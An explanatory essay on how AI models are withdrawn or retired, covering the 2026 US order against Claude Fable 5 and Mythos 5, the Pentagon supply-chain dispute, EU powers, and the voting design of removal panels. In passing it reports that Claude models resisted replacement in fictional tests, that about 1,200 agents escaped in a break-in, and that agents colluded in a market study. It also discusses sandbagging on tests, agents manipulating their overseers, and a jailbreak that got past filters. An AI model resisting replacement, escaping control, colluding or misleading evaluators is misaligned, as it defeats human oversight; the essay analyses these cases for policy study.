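In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic took a middle course between deleting retired models and releasing them publicly. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. One reason for these promises was that some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Keeping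 the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but users can't talk to a model in storage, and if Anthropic went bankrupt, a buyer might not keep the promise.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can keep using a model it doesn't sell. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some wanted training to stop altogether, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

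Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The Hugging Face break-in supports this. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped were running on an internal OpenAI research model, so customers never had a chance to reject it.

A model used only inside the company earns nothing from sales, but it can write code and help build its successor. A rule that restricts only sales could therefore leave the developer with much of the benefit and outsiders with much of the risk. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise that would give companies and scientists limited access to the strongest models. More outsiders could then notice faults, but only in the versions they were allowed to use. The embedded evaluators that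 Amodei proposed in September would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, so they could find a problem before the company had anything to sell.

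## What happens when a government orders an AI model off the market?

A government can remove a model that customers still want. The United States first did this in June 2026, when it removed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. The two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests.

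### Eighteen days in June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past those filters. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

The evidence on whether the government also approved the release comes from unnamed sources. One close to Anthropic said officials knew the launch date and didn't object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Demir (2026) relays the stronger claim that they approved it.

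Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday, June 9. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Several news outlets named Amazon at the time, and Anthropic confirmed it on June 30. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, reports that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it didn't name, also called senior officials.

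The two sides give different accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12. An unnamed official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers, which gives other companies a reason to start checking their users' nationality.

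On June 26, the Commerce Department sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1, though Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

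Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to the letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw and Hindustan Times describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. So although one flaw prompted the order, the government gained some influence over models that didn't exist yet.

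### Did the flaw justify the order?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, defended the order as a reluctant last step. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the filters could fail, and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). This position has some logic. Anthropic had said that the abilities of Mythos were too dangerous for general release, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

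Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It later repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one piece of code in the report that exploited a vulnerability.

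Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, considers both the old and the new filters extremely strong.

On this evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw the models. However, nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and the government may have had other reasons. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company cut off a telecommunications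 company soon after the government asked it to. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do.

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both criticised the order. According to Japan Today, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, said officials should not make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism. Among the opponents, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government could now shut down a model whenever a vulnerability surfaced, whoever reported it. The Cato Institute (2026) called the order a failure to follow the rule of law. Some of the order's defenders, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, had opposed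 AI regulation until a few weeks earlier. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, accused them of intellectual dishonesty.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, provided it rested on outside assessment and had protections against arbitrary use. Much of the argument was therefore about how the government had used the power, and less about whether it should have one.

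### One letter from one department

The letter is called an "is informed" letter because it informs a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that, unlike licence applications, such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said there had been no interagency review (S&P Global (2026)). He wouldn't confirm that Jassy had called, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He referred a question about the underlying analysis to CAISI.

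Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

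It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Commerce could respond that foreign developers can train their own models on the answers, a process called distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules exempt a program's compiled code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

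Anthropic negotiated instead of testing these arguments in court, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. But a customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A company that loses sales every day has a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win in court, so courts may never review a short removal.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sought an explanation from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains their twelve questions, including whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A developer would need those answers to know how to avoid or end such an order.

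### What the reporter stands to gain

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to put in up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it stood to lose from a withdrawal. But it also builds its own AI models and runs cloud services that hackers attack. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. A warning from someone who could lose billions of dollars by giving it is more believable than one from a rival. The public can't judge the other five companies this way without knowing who they are.

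Suppose Birch would gain $30 million in sales if the government withdrew Alder's model. If officials act on any report, Birch gains by reporting a flaw whether or not it exists, so officials learn nothing from its reports.

Now suppose the government tests each claim first, that the test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and that a reporter whose claim fails must pay $10 million:

1. A false claim succeeds one time in ten. Birch expects to gain $3 million and pay $9 million, so it loses $6 million on average and keeps quiet.
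2. A true claim succeeds nine times in ten. Birch expects to gain $27 million and pay $1 million, so it reports.
3. Looking for a flaw costs $5 million, and Birch finds a real one a quarter of the time. A quarter of $26 million is $6.5 million, so Birch looks.

Only someone with a stake in the result would spend $5 million on the search. Birch's self-interest therefore helps the government, provided that someone checks the claims and making false ones is expensive. US procurement law goes further by requiring self-interest. Only a company whose own economic interests are at stake may file a protest with the Government Accountability Office against a federal contract award. In recent years, about half of these protests have brought the protester some kind of relief.

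However, under the penalty, an independent researcher who gains nothing from a report would lose $1 million on average by submitting a true one. It would be better to penalise only reporters who knew their claims were false.

A penalty for lying would also have made no difference in June, because Amazon's technique worked. The dispute was over how much it mattered, and to settle that, officials would have had to try the same requests on other models before acting. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale that would score jailbreaks on what they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover them. These companies sell models or invest in developers that do, so the government should probably not leave the scoring to them.

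The gain from reporting a flaw also depends on the remedy. If the government only required Alder to repair the flaw within a day, Birch might gain $5 million instead of $30 million, and looking for flaws would no longer be worthwhile. A government that uses milder remedies therefore needs another source of reports, such as its own testers or rewards for independent researchers. Anthropic has opened a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, but Anthropic itself decides how to respond to them.

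### The threat without the order

An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the scheme had become one.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. He also said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, in a statement quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared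 GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Suppose a two-week delay costs a developer $100 million and a forced withdrawal costs it $1 billion. The developer will accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10 percent risk of withdrawal. Before June 12, most developers would have put that risk close to zero. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

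When a developer gives in to a threat, there is very little evidence that the threat worked. OpenAI agreed, so it received no order that a court could overturn, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have agreed without the example of Anthropic. It may also have shared some of the government's concerns. In August, the administration finished the voluntary scheme's rules and reportedly declined to publish them. A developer that doesn't know what would trigger a removal has to please the officials who might order one. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use this pressure to favour a political ally or demand changes to what a model says. The Center gives no example of either, but secrecy would make both hard to detect.

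The threat of removal can also change what developers reveal. An administration official told Axios that other existing models fell below the level of Mythos, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This gives developers a reason to make their models do slightly worse on the government's tests. Some observers blamed Anthropic for its own predicament because it had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI. If warnings make removal more likely, other developers would have an incentive to give fewer of them.

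### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The June order came after a separate dispute. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that a formal decision followed on March 3. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work.

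Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the government also stopped other companies from using Claude on Pentagon work when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk." OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, a federal court in California threw out the first designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA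 Designation* reports that the California court issued a permanent injunction.

Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions make no difference because the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found no connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which contradicts the California court.

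The second designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, although the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

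All developers train their models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading, nearly any developer could be a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon objected to one of those refusals. A safety evaluator might give a model credit for the same refusals, so a developer that sells to both the public and the armed forces could face opposite demands. It could build a separate military version, but having one didn't protect Anthropic.

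### How governments have usually excluded suppliers

Governments have long excluded contractors that cheat or perform badly, a penalty called debarment. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the same appeals court ruled that the US government may not debar a company without telling it the charges, hearing its evidence and giving reasons. The federal rules now work roughly like this:

1. An agency official notifies the company of the proposed debarment and the reasons for it.
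2. The company has 30 days to respond.
3. If the response raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and no court has already settled them, the company gets a hearing. It can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses.
4. The official decides whether the evidence makes misconduct more likely than not, and whether the company can be trusted now. New managers or better controls count in its favour.
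5. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. The company can ask for a shorter period or go to court.

The official may debar a company only to protect the government, not as punishment. But the procedure doesn't prevent all early harm, because a company generally can't win new federal contracts while the official is deciding.

The law the appeals court applied to Anthropic also normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond. But an agency head can postpone these steps for urgent national security reasons, and Hegseth did so. The court accepted this, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute and that Anthropic eventually got to respond. A response after the decision is less useful, because the official has already defended the decision in public.

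### Powers written down in advance

The EU and several US states have passed laws specifically for developers of powerful AI models. They differ greatly in what officials can do and in what the developer can expect beforehand:

| Power | Who decides | What the developer normally gets first | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Nothing | Licence requirement, with civil and criminal penalties |
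| Pentagon supply-chain order | Defense secretary | 30 days to respond, unless urgent | Exclusion from Pentagon work |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | At least ten working days to respond, unless urgent | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California's SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court case | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court case | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

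Only the EU law contains an express power to remove a general-purpose AI model from the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the law's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before using any of these powers, it may open a formal discussion in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Anthropic also got its ban lifted by making promises, but only after Commerce had taken its models off the market.

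The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a reasoned alert about a model. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint, which must set out the facts and the rule the developer has allegedly broken. A private call to a finance minister could still start an investigation in Europe, but the Commission would have to give the developer its reasons.

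A developer that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the model earns more than this in Europe, the company might do better to pay the fine and keep selling the model, although few companies would want a long fight with a regulator that can open another case.

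California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly audits. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can also be fined. If a developer promised to withhold a model with certain abilities and then released it, California could fine the developer, but no official could order the model off the market. A model that earns $10 million a day would make enough to pay the largest fine for one violation in less than two and a half hours. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban before the law took effect.

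In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to give the federal government an explicit shutdown power (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with public disclosure and court review. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies that match the problem. In Anthropic's case, the government could have required a new filter by a fixed date while Fable 5 stayed on sale, or restricted access to only its hacking-related functions. A written power could still allow emergency shutdowns but make them expire after a week or two unless officials showed their evidence to a judge.

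## How high should the bar for removal be, and how can a mistake be undone?

A rule for removing AI systems has to say how many people must agree. Suppose nine judges examine a system. Each votes to remove a dangerous system with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k votes for removal is

C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k),

where p is 0.8 or 0.2 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine. Adding up these chances from the required number of votes to nine gives the first two columns of results below. The last two columns show what happens if two of the nine collude.

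| Votes needed | Dangerous systems removed | Safe systems removed | Dangerous systems removed if two judges always vote to keep | Safe systems removed if two judges always vote to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 85% | 15% |
| 6 | 91% | 0.3% | 58% | 3% |
| 7 | 74% | 0.03% | 21% | 0.5% |

Requiring seven votes to remove a system almost eliminates false removals, but it lets two colluding judges protect a dangerous system most of the time, because all seven honest judges must vote for removal.

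The choice of bar also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one reviewed system in ten is dangerous. If all the judges are honest, lowering the bar from seven votes to five causes about 0.7 extra false removals for each false retention it prevents. That ratio falls to 0.07 if two judges always vote to keep, and rises to 9 if two always vote to remove. The lower bar is better if one false retention does more damage than that many false removals.

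An incumbent with money and dependent customers will mostly recruit judges who vote to keep it, which is a reason to set a low bar for removal. There is more reason for a high bar when the judges are rivals, as in the hypothetical council of developers, because they are more likely to collude to remove a member.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Judges can fail together without colluding. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, then n judges carry about as much information as

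n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. On the main test r was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help. Panels of people were about twice as independent, by an estimate that treats the people as interchangeable.

A correlation of 0.39 between judges would substantially change the threshold calculation. Suppose that 39 percent of the time all nine judges share a single verdict, right or wrong, and otherwise they vote independently. If removal requires five votes, they remove 91 percent of dangerous systems and 9 percent of safe ones. If it requires seven, they remove 76 percent of dangerous systems and 8 percent of safe ones. Raising the bar therefore prevents hardly any false removals, and even if removal required unanimity,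 the judges would still remove 8 percent of safe systems.

Other patterns of shared error would give other figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that better models aren't more independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on a general test, but together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons about safety, their majority was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average member. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its effective number of judges and raised its accuracy on the safety questions from 67 to 71 percent.

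Asking one model several times is cheaper but barely improves accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five.

Shared errors also favour some candidates over others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. A model acting as judge therefore overrates weaker models, which share its mistakes, and underrates stronger ones, whose correct answers it marks as wrong. A removal panel made up of such judges could keep a poor model and remove a better one.

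Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For a removal panel, these could be systems whose faults were discovered later. There may be few such systems, but even 20 or 30 would show whether the judges tend to miss the same faults.

### Drawing judges by lot and hiding their votes

As in Venice, drawing lots makes a panel harder to corrupt. Suppose a developer has secretly won over five of the country's 90 qualified experts. If those five sit on a fixed panel of nine, they can block any removal. If the organiser instead draws the nine by lot after the case opens, there is a 58 percent chance that none of the five is on the panel and an 8 percent chance that two or more are. The chance that all five are on it is about one in 350,000. In the fourth century BC, Athens likewise assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the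 trial.

Choosing judges by lottery sacrifices some expertise. Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer. A larger pool includes judges who make more mistakes, but a small one is easier to bribe in advance. A lottery also doesn't correct errors that the whole pool shares.

Secret ballots help against bribery because a briber can't check how the bribed person voted. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that after Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, right-wing parties lost vote share in areas where landowners had controlled many of their workers' votes.

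However, a developer can still pay for the result, which is public. Suppose it promises every judge $100,000 if its dangerous system survives. If removal takes five votes, one judge's vote decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other eight vote for removal, which has a 4.6 percent chance of happening if they are honest. If removal takes seven votes, exactly six of the others must vote for it, and the chance rises to 29 percent. A vote to keep the system is therefore worth about $4,600 to the judge at the lower bar and $29,000 at the higher one, so raising the bar makes this kind of bribe more than six times as effective.

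Hiding votes only until the ballot closes is meant instead to stop judges from copying one another. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, simulated 100 agents reviewing entries for a shared knowledge base. When agents could see earlier votes, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 83 to 74 percent. The agents were scripted, not language models, and one in ten was programmed to follow the voter with the highest reputation. Even so, hiding votes takes almost no extra work, and it helped more than anything else Johnson tested.

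### Publishing the reasons

When a decision comes with a reason, the developer knows what to repair and an appeal body has something to check. In Johnson's design, every voter must choose a reason from a fixed list, such as "unsourced" or "harmful". If many decisions made for the same reason later prove wrong, the organiser can see what the judges keep misjudging.

Publishing detailed reasons also helps the next developer prepare for the test, and it can reveal who voted which way, especially on a small panel. One compromise is to publish a joint statement without names or a vote count, and give the full evidence to the developer and the appeal body, which must both keep it confidential.

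Asking AI judges for reasons may make their verdict worse. When Kohli had the nine models reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike and the panel's accuracy fell from 72 to 69 percent. It may be better to collect votes first and explanations afterwards, although a model's later explanation may not give the real reason for its vote.

### A ladder of sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with persuasion and move up through warnings and fines to suspending and finally revoking a licence. A regulator that can only revoke licences will rarely do so, because revocation is too harsh for most offences, and companies know this. Elinor Ostrom came to a similar conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that had shared forests, pastures or irrigation water for generations. In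 some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand cash and sake on the spot, and banishment was the last resort for repeat offenders.

A ladder also reduces the harm from mistakes, since a warning does little damage to an innocent developer. But light early penalties can make the first offences profitable. In the earlier inspection example, skipping safety tests saved Alder $2 million. If the first violation brings a warning, the second a $1 million fine and the third a removal that costs $8 million, Alder gains $3 million by committing two violations and then stopping, even if the auditor catches both. If its record is cleared after a year, it can start again. The first penalty for a dangerous violation should therefore be higher up the ladder.

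Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tried a ladder on AI agents. Two models ran rival firms that sold the same two products, and they tended to collude by taking one product each. The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each:

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A written ban on collusion | 44% |
| Warnings, fines and timed suspensions | 6% |

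The written ban made no reliable difference. Under the ladder of penalties, fines rose from 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and a firm could recover its standing by competing again. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

The system looked for collusion partly by measuring how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. The researchers measured success in much the same way, which is a weakness because some firms may have learned to look competitive without becoming much more competitive. Profits fell by 16 percent, but that figure includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game the fixed thresholds.

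Johnson's design also has escalating penalties, from warnings through limits on activity to a ban, but no simulated agent ever broke enough rules to trigger the first one. Switching the penalties off left the results exactly the same, so the results provide no evidence for or against them. Johnson points out two problems that human offenders don't pose. An agent without a lasting memory can't learn from a warning, so the system has to block it directly. A banned agent's operator can also create a new one at almost no cost. Some bad behaviour is only a malfunction, which the design handles with a temporary quarantine that doesn't count as an offence.

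*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes graduated penalties without a central enforcer. Once someone has verified a breach, every agent that deals with the offender would restrict it in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing after it has put things right. The paper also suggests that agents could express disapproval of one another, but says nobody knows whether this would change their behaviour.

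### Suspend first, decide later

A temporary measure can have a lower bar than a permanent one. Suppose four votes out of nine are enough to suspend a system for 30 days, during which a new panel of nine decides whether to remove it permanently, which takes at least five votes. The first panel suspends 99.7 percent of dangerous systems and 8.6 percent of safe ones. After the second vote, 97.7 percent of dangerous systems are permanently removed, but only 0.17 percent of safe ones. A single panel with a bar of five votes would remove almost the same share of dangerous systems but more than ten times as many safe ones.

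Using two stages requires twice as many judges and takes one safe system in twelve off the market for a month. The gain depends on how independent the second panel is. A panel made up of the same AI models and shown the same evidence would probably vote the same way and add nothing.

With an expiry date, whoever wants a removal to continue has to justify it. In US federal courts, emergency orders issued without hearing the other side expire after at most 14 days unless the court extends them for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. Anthropic's models, by contrast, came back when officials decided to lift the controls. Officials can renew a suspension repeatedly out of habit, though, and a developer can stall until it expires. Limiting renewals, and pausing the countdown while a developer withholds evidence, would address both problems.

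Appeals should go to people who haven't already defended the decision. In Johnson's design, a disputed decision goes to a panel that excludes the original reviewers and needs a larger quorum. Each member can file only a limited number of disputes and loses reputation if a dispute fails. In urgent cases, such as leaked personal data, a single reviewer can hide an entry immediately, before a full review.

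If only developers can appeal, the appeal body will correct mistaken removals but never mistaken decisions to keep a system. People harmed by a system should therefore be able to challenge the decision to keep it, perhaps only if they bring new evidence.

A model can return within a day of a successful appeal, but its customers may have signed contracts elsewhere and its engineers may have left. A regulator could make the return easier by letting a suspended developer keep its staff, its weights and its other products, much as Athens let its exiles keep their property. The regulator could also compensate developers for wrongful removals. A party that asks a US federal court for an emergency order usually has to put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt. A regulator that had to pay for its mistakes would probably make fewer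 false removals and more false retentions.

### Naming a successor

Germany's 1949 constitution lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, a rule known as the constructive vote of no confidence. Under the Weimar Republic, parties that agreed on nothing else could join forces to bring down a government and then fail to form another. Parliament has used the constructive vote to replace a chancellor once, in October 1982, when Helmut Kohl succeeded Helmut Schmidt. Spain adopted the rule in 1978, and only one of the six motions in its parliament since then has succeeded.

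The other German attempt, in April 1972, also shows the limits of a secret ballot. Rainer Barzel needed 249 votes to replace Willy Brandt and got 247, although his side had expected to win. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said that the service had paid a member of Barzel's own party 50,000 marks. With a margin that small, buying a few votes can change the result. Most members of the governing parties openly stayed in their seats instead of voting, so they had no chance to defect in secret.

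A successor rule suits an AI system that people rely on every day. A hospital that has to name and test a replacement before it drops its diagnostic model won't leave its doctors without one. Under the same rule, OpenAI's board would have had to look for a chief executive acceptable to the staff before dismissing Sam Altman.

But requiring a majority to agree on a successor before removing an incumbent also protects bad incumbents. Suppose three of five officials consider Alder's model dangerous. Two of them would replace it only with Birch's and the third only with Cedar's, so no successor gets three votes and Alder's model stays. Alder could also prevent rivals from being ready to take over, for example by making records hard to transfer. It would be safer to require a successor for a planned replacement but never for an emergency suspension.

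### AI agents whose permission runs out

*Resourced Authority*, by Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), reverses the burden completely. In this design, an AI agent runs on a computing licence that expires unless the people it affects renew it:

1. Verified people spend a special currency for or against the agent.
2. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each count as (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts as only 36.
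3. The agent gets a licence if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. The margin for starting is higher than the one for continuing, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching the agent on and off.
4. The licence sets a budget of computing power, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip stops.
5. If an investigation finds that the agent did harm, and the finding survives any appeal, the deployer loses a deposit, which goes to objectors who were harmed.

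A decision to halt the agent leads to a pause and a review, not permanent removal. The design requires no successor and no majority for removal, because the agent stops if its supporters lose interest. That is convenient for a research tool but risky for an agent that runs a power grid, where someone would have to arrange a backup first.

The formula favours many small contributors over a few rich ones, which makes fake identities valuable. If the objector split the 36 units among four false names, the units would count as (4 × 3)² = 144 and defeat the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. They also exclude general consumer chatbots, which have no clear group of affected people, and agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. The paper offers a formal model and proofs, but no experiment.

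The paper calls the agent manipulating voters the central open problem. An agent that talks to the people who fund it can persuade them, create the appearance of popular support or behave especially well before a renewal. The formula makes this worse, because a sixth supporter who gives only 1 unit raises the agent's total from 100 to 121. An agent with thousands of users might need to persuade each of them only slightly. The campaign to save GPT-4o suggests how strongly users can defend a model they like.

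Chandra and colleagues propose basing penalties on verified outcomes instead of opinions, and separating the people who operate the agent from those who govern it. They say these measures limit the problem without solving it. Judges would be harder to charm if they were drawn by lot from people who don't use the agent and worked from its records instead of talking to it. These judges would still need records that the agent couldn't edit, and for many kinds of harm they would have to rely on accounts from users the agent had already won over.
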